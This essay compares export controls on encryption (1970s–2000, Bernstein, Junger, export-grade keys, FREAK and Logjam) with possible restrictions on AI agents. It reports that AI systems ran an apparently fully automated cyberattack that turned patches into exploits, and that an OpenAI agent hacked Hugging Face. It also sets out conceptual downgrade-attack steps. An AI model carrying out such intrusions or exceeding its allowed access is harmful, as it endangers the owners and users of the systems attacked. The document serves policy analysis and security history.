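# Lessons from drone and encryption controls for restricting AI agents

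## How access controls on dual-use technology work

Access controls on dual-use technology are the laws, licences and technical measures that governments and manufacturers use to try to keep useful technology from people who would misuse it, while keeping it available to everyone else. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) traces US controls from 1970s limits on high-performance computers, aimed at the Soviet Union, through the argument over encryption in the 1990s, to recent restrictions on advanced computer chips. In 2026 governments began to ask whether the same methods would work on AI systems that can break into computers.

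In US export law, a dual-use item has civil applications as well as military, terrorist or mass-destruction ones, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*. The Bureau is the Commerce Department office that licenses exports of such items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These regulations also cover purely civilian items and some purely military ones that do not warrant the stricter rules for arms. Outside the law, people use the term more broadly, for anything with ordinary civilian uses and military, criminal or otherwise dangerous ones. The broader sense suits hacking tools better, because the feared user may well be a criminal gang and not an army.

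### Control lists and end-use controls

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a licence before sending goods, software or knowledge abroad or to foreign persons. Officials can write one as a control list, which defines the items that need a licence by technical parameters, such as the length of an encryption key or the flight time of a drone. They can also write an end-use control, which depends on who the buyer is or what the item will be used for. The American control list, the Commerce Control List, has ten categories, which run from nuclear items through electronics and computers to propulsion systems, according to the University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items*.

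American controls on carbon fibre depend on its technical properties and, for some grades, on who will use it and for what. The fibre goes into bicycle frames and tennis rackets, and also into aircraft and missiles. Two entries on the American control list, 1C010 and 1C210, cover certain grades by their technical properties, and sellers of those grades have to take the list into account even if the customer makes rackets. Some grades outside both entries are still subject to a rule on military end uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies this rule to fibres for composite structures with a specific modulus of at least 3.18 million metres and a specific tensile strength of at least 76,200 metres. (These figures are in metres because they divide the fibre's stiffness or strength by its weight per unit of volume.) The seller needs a licence if the fibre is going to a military user or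 for a military purpose in one of several countries, including Burma, Cambodia, China and Nicaragua (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Control Policy*, 2024). The rule does not apply when a Chinese bicycle factory buys the same fibre.

Each method fails in different cases. A list burdens the racket maker who wants the best fibre but misses the army that is content with the second best. An end-use rule can catch that army, but much depends on what the seller knows. The American rule on nuclear propulsion for ships, for example, applies to an exporter who knows that the technology is for such a project, and the Bureau of Industry and Security counts "reason to know" as knowledge. A buyer with a good front company can ensure that the seller has no reason to know. Lists also become outdated in fast-moving fields, as ordinary products improve past the fixed thresholds that officials set. Regulators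 therefore combine the methods. The fibre rule, for example, takes the buyer into account only if the material meets a technical threshold.

### Licences and what escapes them

The exporter applies to the Bureau, which approves or refuses the application. The rules also cover re-export from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that the rules can also apply to foreign-made goods if 25 percent or more of their content is controlled American content.

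Refusing a licence achieves little if the customer can buy the same thing from somebody else. Foreign availability, which means that suppliers outside the control offer an equivalent item, is therefore a standard ground for lifting a control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets four tests. The country in question must be able to get the item, the source must be outside the United States, the quality must be comparable, and the quantity must be large enough to make the American control ineffective. A company whose application the Bureau has refused on national security grounds has 90 days to claim foreign availability, and it may offer foreign sales catalogues or photographs as evidence. The Secretary of Commerce then has four months to decide. If the item passes all four tests, the Secretary lifts the national security control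 or approves the sale, unless there is a foreign policy reason not to or the President overrides the finding. If the President overrides it, he or she must open negotiations with the supplying countries' governments to end the foreign supply.

The procedure appears to be little used. Its definitions, which the Bureau last amended in 1997, still list Estonia and Lithuania as "controlled countries", and it exempts from mandatory review the encryption products that the US government classed as munitions until 1996. Its central test is still a good one, because a control fails it only if rival products of comparable quality are available in sufficient quantity.

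US export controls mostly don't cover published information. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, unclassified software or technology is exempt once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further spread, whether in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives free smartphone apps as an everyday example. The two exceptions are for things that governments especially feared: some published encryption software, and files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. The exemption matters for AI because a developer that posts a model for anyone to download and pass on would seem to have published it.

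An export can also take place without anything leaving the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* defines a deemed export as the sharing of controlled technology or source code with a foreigner within the United States. No equipment has to move, according to Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*. Suppose a firm in Texas hires an Indian engineer on a temporary visa and shows her controlled source code. The law treats this as an export to India, so the firm needs any licence required to send the code there. Permanent residents and naturalised citizens are exempt. If a person has two foreign nationalities, the most recent citizenship or permanent residence normally determines which country the export is treated as going to. In doubtful cases, the Bureau considers which country the person has stronger family, work and financial ties to.

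Two exceptions limit the rule's effect on ordinary work. The rule excludes fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. It also excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. The engineer in Texas may therefore run the finished program but may not study how it works.

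### Where access can be cut off

Access controls on a technology can apply to the finished product, its parts, the knowledge behind it, or a service that runs it. For a drone, the product is the aircraft, and the parts include its motors, camera and chips. For an AI model, the product is a very large file of numbers, and the main parts are the chips that train and run it.

A finished product is easy to define and to stop at customs, but hard to get back once sold. Restricting the parts works best where there is a chokepoint, meaning a supplier, input or service that users cannot easily replace and whose owner can withhold it. Khlaaf and colleagues doubt that AI offers a clean chokepoint, arguing that AI systems contain no special hardware or software that a government could restrict without also restricting ordinary computing. Their argument is more about the harm to other computer users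 than about whether a control would work, and they acknowledge that the United States already controls certain AI chips. Knowledge is the hardest to control. A government can license the sharing of unpublished designs, as the deemed-export rule does, but a single lawful publication can end its control over them.

A service differs from a shipped product because the customer never possesses the technology. Customers send requests and receive results, and the provider can check who they are, monitor what they ask for and later cut off their access. Export law developed around shipments and has had to adapt to services. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule clarifying how its controls apply to software and technology that people send or store electronically, including through cloud computing. The US order of June 2026 against foreign use of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two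 models from the American company Anthropic, restricted access to a service.

However, outsiders can still copy a model offered only as a service by collecting its answers and training a second model to imitate them, a technique called model extraction. Khlaaf and colleagues cite this as a reason to think that guarding the original file is futile. Their argument shows that such copying is possible, but not how quickly it happens or how good the copy is, and the value of a restriction largely depends on both.

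### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. It might create files, act on websites or delegate work to other agents (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The model inside the agent may be closed or open-weight. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or an authorised host. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training.

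How far safeguards can be relied on depends on whether a model is closed or open-weight. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. A closed model's filters and monitoring run on the provider's machines. With an open-weight model, everything runs on the machines of the user, who may not want the safeguards. An assessment summarized by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, found that misuse is therefore harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models.

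Governments worry most that agents can find flaws in software and write exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people (quoted in TechInformed). By November they could, and the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from end to end. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains the method. Whenever a vendor publishes a patch, the system compares the code before and after, infers the flaw from the change, drafts an exploit and launches it, with no human at any stage. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. Lack of skill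 is no longer much of a barrier either. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes finding a real flaw in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 sites use. He had no coding experience, and it took him six hours with two free AI models.

Some other evidence is weaker than it looks. Google counted 22 zero-days (flaws unknown to the vendor) that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025, but a count of attacks does not show who or what found the flaws. After a patch to the programming language PHP in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work. According to Otto's account, the Russian-speaking group's system combined leading models with locally hosted ones. This is more relevant to access controls, because no provider can switch off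 a model that runs on an attacker's own computer.

The same skill is also used for defence. Otto found his flaw for a story and reported it, and security teams do the same work professionally. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the February assessment warns that restricting harmful uses can slow the development of agents that find flaws before attackers do. A rule about who may use an agent also doesn't help when the developer is the user, as in the summer of 2026, when an agent belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked the AI development platform Hugging Face.

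### How to judge a control

The history of encryption, drones and AI agents offers very different controls, and the same five questions can be put to all of them.

1. Who could withhold the item? One company with a switch is in a stronger position than forty governments with customs officers.
2. How long did the control delay an equivalent? This is the lag, the time between the release of a restricted capability and the arrival of an equivalent outside the restriction.
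3. What did it cost attackers, in money, time, skill or quality?
4. What did it cost legitimate users, including those who gave up and never applied for a licence?
5. What replaced the restricted item, and did the replacement leave the authorities with more control or less?

All of them require a comparison with what would have happened anyway. Bengio and colleagues use "marginal risk" to mean the risk that a model's release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Foreign availability applies much the same idea to goods.

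Critics often count a control as a failure once an equivalent turns up outside it. That is too strict. Let *h* be the harm that the control prevents in each month that it still bites, and *L* the lag in months. Let *P* be the worth of whatever defences people build during the lag. On the other side, let *c* be the monthly cost to legitimate users and *T* the number of months that the control stays in force. The control was worth having if

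*hL* + *P* > *cT*.

A lag can be useful even if it is temporary. An intelligence agency that can read its targets' messages for five more years gains five years of intelligence, even if it then loses access. Software flaws also involve the other term, *P*, because defenders can use the lag to fix them. Suppose a new agent can find 1,000 serious flaws in common programs, and defenders who get it first can fix half of the remaining flaws every three months. If attackers obtain an equally capable agent after six months, 250 flaws would remain.

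Those numbers are made up, and they make the argument look stronger than it is. Programmers introduce new flaws as they fix old ones. A more serious problem is that a fix protects users only once they install it, and the system that Google described uses the fix as a guide to attack them before they do. If defenders publish patches faster than users install them, *P* may be small or even negative. A delay helps most when the people who would use it well have the restricted tool from the start and the staff to act on what it finds.

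The cost, on the right-hand side of the inequality, keeps growing until somebody lifts the control, while the benefit stops growing when the lag ends. The control's duration, *T*, can exceed the lag, *L*, by years. A foreign availability review is in effect a way to bring *T* back down towards *L*. A control can also shorten the lag, since customers it shuts out may pay someone else to build a substitute.

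## US export controls on encryption up to 2000

For about fifty years the United States restricted exports of encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. For most of that time the law classed encryption with weapons. The government dropped most of the controls in January 2000, and people still disagree about whether they ever worked.

### Key length and eavesdropping

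Most encryption combines an algorithm, a mathematical procedure that makes readable text unreadable, with a key that acts as a password (*Junger v. Daley*, Sixth Circuit, 2000). The algorithm need not be secret. If it is well designed, an eavesdropper without the key can do no better than try every possible key. A key is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and each added bit doubles the number of keys to try.

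A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. That sounds like a lot, but in January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found one in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer, according to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996). Testing every key would have taken the machine 15 days. A 128-bit key has 88 more bits, so the search is longer by a factor of

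2¹²⁸ / 2⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁸ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶,

and the student's computer would need about 13 trillion trillion years. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, lies between the two. Its 56-bit keys take 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long to search as 40-bit keys. That is about 2,700 years on the same computer, which puts DES out of reach for a student but not for an organisation that can afford a roomful of specialised chips. The user, meanwhile, pays almost nothing for a longer key.

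The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, was the agency with the most to lose from strong encryption abroad. A State Department official quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) argued that if encryption products spread, foreign targets could more easily deny the government information vital to national security. The NSA had reason to want foreign encryption to be rare as well as weak. Diffie and Landau (2005) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to determine whether a message is worth recording. While few people encrypt, encrypted messages stand out and the agency can record them, but once many people do, even with weak keys, the recordings fill up its disks. The legal scholar Michael Froomkin adds in *It Came From Planet Clipper*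 that widespread encryption hampers traffic analysis, the study of who communicates with whom.

### Encryption on the Munitions List

Until the 1970s, almost all buyers of encryption were governments and their armed forces. Then engineers at IBM developed the cipher that became DES, and academic researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Diffie, who was one of those inventors, and Landau write that the NSA first tried to control the research. The agency hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily show the NSA their papers. Products were easier to control because export law already applied to them.

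The State Department, on the NSA's advice, kept encryption on the US Munitions List, the control list for arms. The listing covered both hardware and software, and officials extended it to programs that contained no encryption but let users plug in their own. An exporter normally needed a licence specific to the product and the customer, and getting one could take months. This suited makers of cipher machines for embassies but not software companies, which often sell through dealers and never learn who the buyers are. The department could refuse a licence on very general grounds, and no court could review the refusal. Officials could consider whether comparable products were available abroad, but they did not have to.

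From 1983 the government loosened the rules in stages. Banks could get encryption of any strength for money transactions, and the State Department usually let the foreign subsidiaries of American firms have strong products for their own use. In 1992 the NSA and the software industry agreed on quick approval for mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits. The National Research Council found no analytical basis for that number and supposed that it came from political bargaining. The limit probably satisfied neither side. Diffie and Landau estimated that a personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month, so it could not protect a company's product plans for long enough. Yet even 40-bit encryption would have hampered the NSA's collection if enough people had used it.

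### PGP, Bernstein and Junger

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. It used keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year before the case ended without charges or explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a printed book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The government did not challenge the book, and Diffie and Landau suspect that this contributed to the end of the investigation. A prosecutor would have had to explain to a jury why the program was a munition when anybody could mail the book abroad.

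Daniel Bernstein took much the same question to court in February 1995. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had noticed that the rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a fixed-length output from which nobody can recover the input. He thought the distinction absurd, and to show why, he wrote Snuffle, a program that turns a hash function into an encryption system. The code took up fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything by itself, because he had left out the hash function. The State Department nevertheless told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to publish the code, a set of instructions in English, or his academic paper. It later gave up its claim to the paper.

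A district judge, Marilyn Patel, ruled in his favour, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her ruling by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. A rule that made them get a licence before publishing was therefore a prior restraint on speech, which the First Amendment permits only if the law strictly limits the officials who run it. The limits in the export rules were very loose. Officials could refuse a licence if they thought the export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, applications referred to the president had no deadline, and no court could review the result.

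The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow. They did not hold that all software is speech, and they expressed no opinion on compiled object code. Judge Thomas Nelson, who dissented, argued that most people want encryption code for what it does, not for any message it may convey. He has a point, since few PGP users are likely to have read its code.

On September 30, 1999, less than five months after Bernstein's victory, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, in an order also titled *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). The government then rewrote the regulations, and the rehearing never took place. The court sent the case back to the lower court in April 2000, according to the Clearinghouse's history of the litigation, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Three years later Judge Patel, who had ruled for Bernstein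 from the start, held that he had no standing to challenge the new rules.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department, which by then ran the controls, let him export the printed chapter of his textbook but told him that an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained the controlled code. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that opinion still stands. The court added that national security can outweigh this protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it. It did not decide whether the government had shown this, and sent the case back to the lower court to reconsider under the new regulations.

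### From munition to commercial product

While Bernstein's suit was going on, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, was reviewing the whole policy at the request of Congress. Thirteen of its sixteen members received security clearances. In 1996 the committee concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It advised the government to make DES products easy to export and to relax the controls step by step, without abolishing them. Opponents of the controls had expected the committee to back the administration because former officials were so prominent among its members.

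In November 1996 President Clinton partly relaxed the controls by moving civilian encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List. The Bureau of Export Administration's (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) sets out the terms. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build or market products with key recovery, a form of key escrow that lets officials read encrypted data without the user's knowledge. The Bureau checked every six months that companies were keeping to their plans.

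The transfer should also have helped exporters because the Commerce Department normally has to consider whether similar products are available abroad. The president exempted encryption from that requirement. He determined that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that the facts were too secret for public debate or for the courts. He also withdrew the usual exemption for published software. Source code now needed a licence if it was on a disk but not if it was printed in a book, which made the awkward distinction from the PGP affair official policy.

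The 56-bit compromise soon looked out of date. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, demonstrated a machine that cost less than $250,000 and found a DES key in 56 hours. If a charity could do this, so could any foreign government or large criminal organisation, so businesses had little reason to buy American products limited to 56-bit keys. That September the administration let companies export 56-bit products more freely, but Diffie and Landau write that customers by then expected 128 bits.

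Opponents of the controls could also point to growing foreign competition. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products and 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used algorithms stronger than DES. The researchers judged foreign and American products to be comparable in quality on average.

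Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey, and a count of products is weak evidence of their quality. The National Research Council had examined brochures and manuals from an earlier round of the same survey and found that one British product accepted single-character keys, while a Danish one restricted its keys in a way that would leave many users with less than 40 bits of protection. The surveyors had obtained physical copies of fewer than 10 percent of the products they listed. American programs were not obviously better. An amateur reviewer with ordinary programming tools got into the "protected" files of four out of eight popular American programs in under two hours.

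### The January 2000 rule and what remains

Vice President Al Gore announced the end of the old policy on September 16, 1999. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on January 14, let American companies export encryption of any key length to individuals, businesses and other non-government buyers almost anywhere, and sell retail products to foreign governments. The Bureau still required a review of most products before export, but a company could ship to non-government customers after 30 days if it had heard nothing. People who published free source code only had to tell the Bureau where it was, which they could do by email. The embargo on seven states that the US government accused of supporting terrorism, including Iran and North Korea, stayed in place.

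Companies still needed a licence to sell non-retail products to foreign governments. The rule thus moved controls away from key length and closer to end use. Diffie and Landau call it a clever compromise, because national communications systems are the main target of American interception and the rule kept products for protecting them out of the retail category. Six months later, the US government dropped the licence requirement for European Union members and their close partners, within weeks of the EU announcing free trade in encryption among the same countries.

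The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes a system of reviews before sale, reports afterwards, and licences for sales to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. A lighter version survives. Encryption is still on the Commerce Control List, but companies can export most consumer products without a licence, often after classifying the products themselves. Stricter rules apply to specialised items such as network infrastructure, to some government customers and to embargoed countries. Since 2021 people who publish source code have had to notify the government only if the cryptography is non-standard.

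### Why the government gave way

Foreign availability did not end the controls by itself. Steven Walker, the president of the security firm Trusted Information Systems, told Congress about foreign products in October 1993, and the government kept the controls for six more years. For half of that time, the president's order made foreign availability legally irrelevant. CSPRI, George Washington University's policy institute, claims in *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* that the 1999 survey "arguably" led to changes in the rules. The timing fits, because Hoffman and colleagues published the survey in June and Gore made his announcement in September, but officials had known for years that foreign products were available.

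The lawsuits had less effect than their fame suggests. Judge Patel's order never took effect, because she suspended it while the government appealed. Even a complete victory for Bernstein might have freed only source code, and companies such as Microsoft and Netscape sold object code. The litigation probably did shape the new rule, which treated published source code leniently and so removed the best ground for a constitutional challenge. Diffie and Landau report that the government was relieved to avoid a Supreme Court decision that might have struck down the controls on such code altogether.

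Industry had complained of lost sales since well before 1996, and the complaint gained political force as online commerce grew. Few American voters had any use for encryption in 1992, but by 1999 they were typing credit card numbers into websites, and an industry depended on their feeling safe doing so. Meanwhile, American companies were losing business to a German firm, Brokat. According to a federal advisory committee quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, Brokat scarcely existed in 1994 but won half of the European market for internet banking software within about four years. It started by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By then encryption made up no more than a tenth of its revenue, so the Americans had lost a market much larger than the one for encryption.

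Members of Congress responded to this pressure by introducing bills to loosen the controls, starting in 1996, but they lacked the votes to override a veto. In 1999 one of these bills, the Security and Freedom through Encryption Act, passed all five House committees with jurisdiction and was headed to the floor when the administration gave in. Congress then took no further action on the encryption bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. By conceding before a bill passed, the administration kept the power to write the rules. Gore, who was running for president, also had reason to want Silicon Valley's support.

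Diffie and Landau mention other pressures. Volunteers around the world were writing open-source software, which no single manufacturer controlled. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial products, but those products would be secure enough only if manufacturers could sell the same versions abroad. Europeans had also learned of ECHELON, an American-led interception network, and were less willing to follow Washington's lead. Online commerce was probably the strongest pressure. It made the controls costly enough that a majority in Congress might have acted, and foreign competitors made that cost visible.

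### Whether the controls failed

People usually cite the spread of PGP as evidence that the controls failed. One man, working without a company, gave strong encryption to anyone with an internet connection, and a federal investigation could not reverse its spread. If the aim was to keep strong encryption from every determined foreigner, the controls had failed long before PGP was released in 1991. Major powers designed their own ciphers, and the National Research Council reports that some important targets already used encryption that was practically unbreakable.

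Officials told the council's committee that they only wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, and that they expected their ability to read foreign traffic to decline in the long run anyway. By that standard, even opponents thought the controls had worked. Diffie and Landau, who welcomed the end of the controls, write that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) still treats export controls as the most powerful obstacle to the spread of encryption, eight years after PGP's release. Critics often argued both that the controls were useless and that they kept people from protecting themselves, but both claims can be true only if the controls stopped some people and not others.

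PGP was a separate program that users had to find, install and learn, with no established company to support it. The National Research Council thought that probably hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download such software. However, corporate customers were unlikely to rely on it, and most people use whatever comes with the programs they already have. American firms made most of those programs, and a 1996 joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose software abroad with built-in encryption. Export controls that slowed American firms in adding encryption therefore slowed its adoption by almost everyone. This also helped the NSA sort traffic, because the few messages sent by PGP users attracted attention as long as most others were unencrypted.

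By February 1996 Netscape was selling Americans and Canadians a browser with 128-bit encryption, while foreigners got a weaker version. The January 2000 rule opened American 128-bit products to foreign customers generally, about four years later. The delay for DES was about 21 years, since the American government adopted it as a standard in 1977 and did not allow general exports without key-recovery conditions until 1998. These figures are upper limits on the real delay, because banks and some other businesses had exemptions, and customers like Brokat's could buy elsewhere.

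These figures also measure the availability of encryption, not its use. Few Americans used encryption in the mid-1990s, although no law stopped them. The National Research Council therefore could not tell how much of the low use abroad was due to the controls and how much to indifference, and guessed that both contributed. However, the United States is an imperfect comparison because the controls held back encryption there too, as manufacturers that earned half their revenue abroad preferred to make a single exportable version. Diffie and Landau think that by the end this domestic effect was at least as important to the government as the effect abroad.

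The evidence from after 2000 is better, and it favours the sceptics. Encryption use did not jump once the controls were gone, as it should have if they had been the main thing holding it back. Most web pages were still sent unencrypted a decade later. Diffie and Landau themselves blame technical difficulty and weak demand as well as politics: a secure system is expensive to set up, and most of the benefit comes only when nearly everyone has joined. The committee's finding that export controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing encryption worldwide still seems right, but much of the delay would have happened without them.

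Whatever delay the controls achieved, they also burdened legitimate users. Kerberos mainly checked the identity of people logging in to a network, a use the rules were supposed to leave alone. But it also contained a little code for secrecy, and most sites that distributed it stripped out all the cryptography to be safe. An American multinational told the National Research Council that intruders had broken into a customer-support office in China and apparently copied computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but export rules had made it hard to install there because a Chinese company owned the site. The Ninth Circuit majority found evidence that cryptographers were censoring themselves for fear of harming later licence applications. Nobody has measured the total burden on legitimate users. It grew quickly in the late 1990s as commerce moved online, just when foreign substitutes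 were making the controls less useful. In the inequality above, *c* was rising while *h* was falling, so the case for lifting the controls was far stronger in 1998 than in 1988.

The amount of intelligence gained because of the controls is still secret. Supporters told the National Research Council that a significant fraction of the traffic intercepted around the world was unencrypted, but this does not show that export controls were the reason or that the contents were valuable. The best public clue is that the council's committee, most of whose members had security clearances, recommended loosening the controls but not abolishing them. Whatever the members learned in confidence did not persuade them that the benefits of the existing policy justified all its drawbacks.

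## Export-grade keys and the Clipper chip

In the 1990s the US government also tried to let people use encryption without losing its own ability to listen. Companies could export products if the keys were short enough for the NSA to break. Engineers called these keys export-grade. The government also offered the public a chip called Clipper, which had a strong cipher, but planned to keep a copy of every chip's key. Hardly anyone bought Clipper, but export-grade keys went into software all over the world. In 2015 and 2016 researchers used them to break connections that had nothing to do with exports.

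### Two versions of one browser

To open a secure connection, a browser and a website's server first agree on a secret key. They then use it with an ordinary cipher to scramble everything they send. The export rules weakened both steps by limiting the public key that protected the agreement to 512 bits and the cipher to 40 secret bits.

The usual method for the first step was RSA, a form of public-key cryptography. The server publishes a number *N*, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent *e*. The browser encrypts a message *m* by raising it to the power *e* and keeping the remainder after division by *N*. With *N* = 33 and *e* = 3, the message 4 becomes 31, because 4³ = 64 = 33 + 31. An eavesdropper who works out that 33 = 3 × 11 can calculate the decrypting exponent, 7, and recover the message, because 31⁷ leaves a remainder of 4. 33 is easy to factor, but nobody knows a quick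 way to factor a product of two very large primes. Factoring is still much faster than trying every possible key, so an RSA key must be far longer than a cipher key to give the same protection. Researchers first factored a 512-bit *N*, which has about 155 digits, in 1999, according to *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015).

SSLv2, Netscape's 1995 protocol for secure connections, met the 40-bit limit by having the browser send part of a longer key unencrypted (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, *DROWN*, 2016). With a 128-bit key, the browser sent 88 bits unencrypted, so an eavesdropper had to guess only the other 40.

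The international version of Netscape's browser had weaker encryption than the American version. It used 40-bit encryption up to release 4.51 and 56-bit encryption in releases 4.6 and 4.7, according to SillyDog701's hobbyist archive, *Which encryption level of Netscape browser do I have?* Little stopped people from taking the American version abroad. Weinstein (1996), in *Re: Netscape does the right thing*, quotes a message about a $49 computer book that came with the American version on a CD. The publisher had put a small yellow "NOT FOR EXPORT" tag on the back cover.

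Later, a software switch separated the international version of Netscape's browser from the domestic one. Netscape got permission to let foreigners use 128-bit encryption with approved banks, and a special certificate on the bank's server turned it on in the browser that customers already had. The international version contained the strong cipher all along, and Fortify, a free program written in Australia, turned it on for other sites too.

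After the government lifted the key-length limits in January 2000, Netscape offered its 128-bit browser worldwide in 23 languages, as reported in InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser*. But many people still had old browsers, so server operators kept the weak options switched on, and programmers kept the code for them in their libraries.

### FREAK and Logjam

Beurdouche and colleagues found that servers that still supplied export-grade keys on request left connections open to attack, even though by 2015 the major browsers no longer asked for such keys. They discovered the attack, called FREAK, while sending messages to encryption libraries in the wrong order to see which libraries would reject them. To use it, an attacker must be able to alter traffic between the browser and the server, for example by controlling a Wi-Fi network or an internet provider.

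1. The browser asks the server for ordinary, strong RSA. The attacker changes the request to export-grade RSA.
2. The server agrees to export-grade RSA. The attacker changes the reply so that the browser believes it is getting strong RSA.
3. The server sends its certificate, which contains a strong 2,048-bit key, and then a temporary 512-bit key.
4. The browser did not ask for a temporary key and should break off. Because of a bug, it accepts the weak key in place of the strong one.
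5. The browser uses the weak key to encrypt the secret from which both sides will derive their cipher key. The attacker factors the weak key, recovers the secret, and can read and change everything that follows.

The protocol has a check against such tampering. Before any data flows, each side sends a code calculated from all the messages it has seen. But the calculation also uses the shared secret, so an attacker who has recovered the secret can forge the code. Factoring a key took hours, but many servers reused the same temporary key for days, so an attacker could factor it in advance. Researchers did this for the key on the NSA's website for about $100, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). The cryptographer Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015) also lists the websites of the White House and the tax service, and the FBI's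 tip page, as exposed.

Beurdouche and colleagues report that a scan of the public internet found more than 25 percent of servers offering HTTPS, the secure form of web traffic, still accepted export-grade RSA. Users were at risk only if their browser also had the bug, but Safari, Chrome and Internet Explorer were all affected on at least some devices. Among servers whose certificates browsers trust, the share accepting export-grade RSA fell from 36.7 percent on March 3, 2015 to 6.5 percent in a later scan, according to Censys' *The FREAK Attack*. Most of those servers belonged to a few large companies that deliver web pages on behalf of others and could fix many sites at once. But among the million most popular sites, the share had fallen only from 9.6 to 8.5 percent.

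*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues) described a second attack that year, Logjam, which needed no browser bug. It targeted Diffie-Hellman key exchange, the main alternative to RSA. The server chooses a large prime *p* and a base *g*, picks a secret number *b*, and sends *gᵇ* mod *p* (the remainder after dividing *gᵇ* by *p*). The browser picks a secret number *a* and sends *gᵃ* mod *p*. Both can now calculate *gᵃᵇ* mod *p*, but an eavesdropper would first have to work out *a* or *b*, which is impractical if *p* is large enough. Export rules limited *p* to 512 bits.

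The attacker again changes the browser's request to an export-grade one and disguises the server's reply. The server signs the numbers it sends, but the signature does not cover the name of the requested option. The browser therefore receives a 512-bit prime with a valid signature and treats it as the server's normal choice. Most popular browsers accepted primes that short.

The attacker then has to find *b* before the browser gives up. Most of the work depends only on *p*, and servers rarely chose their own *p*. Of the popular sites that supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman, 92 percent used one of two primes. Adrian and colleagues spent a week of computing on each prime, after which they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. They kept Firefox waiting by sending it harmless warnings that reset its timer. Apache's developers had added the more common prime to their widely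 used web server program in 2005, five years after the export limit ended.

In March 2015 the same researchers scanned the public internet and a list of the million most popular sites to see which servers would accept export-grade Diffie-Hellman. Of the 539,000 popular sites that used HTTPS, 8.4 percent accepted it. Of 14.3 million servers with trusted certificates, 4.9 percent accepted it, and the researchers estimated that 3.4 percent were open to attack.

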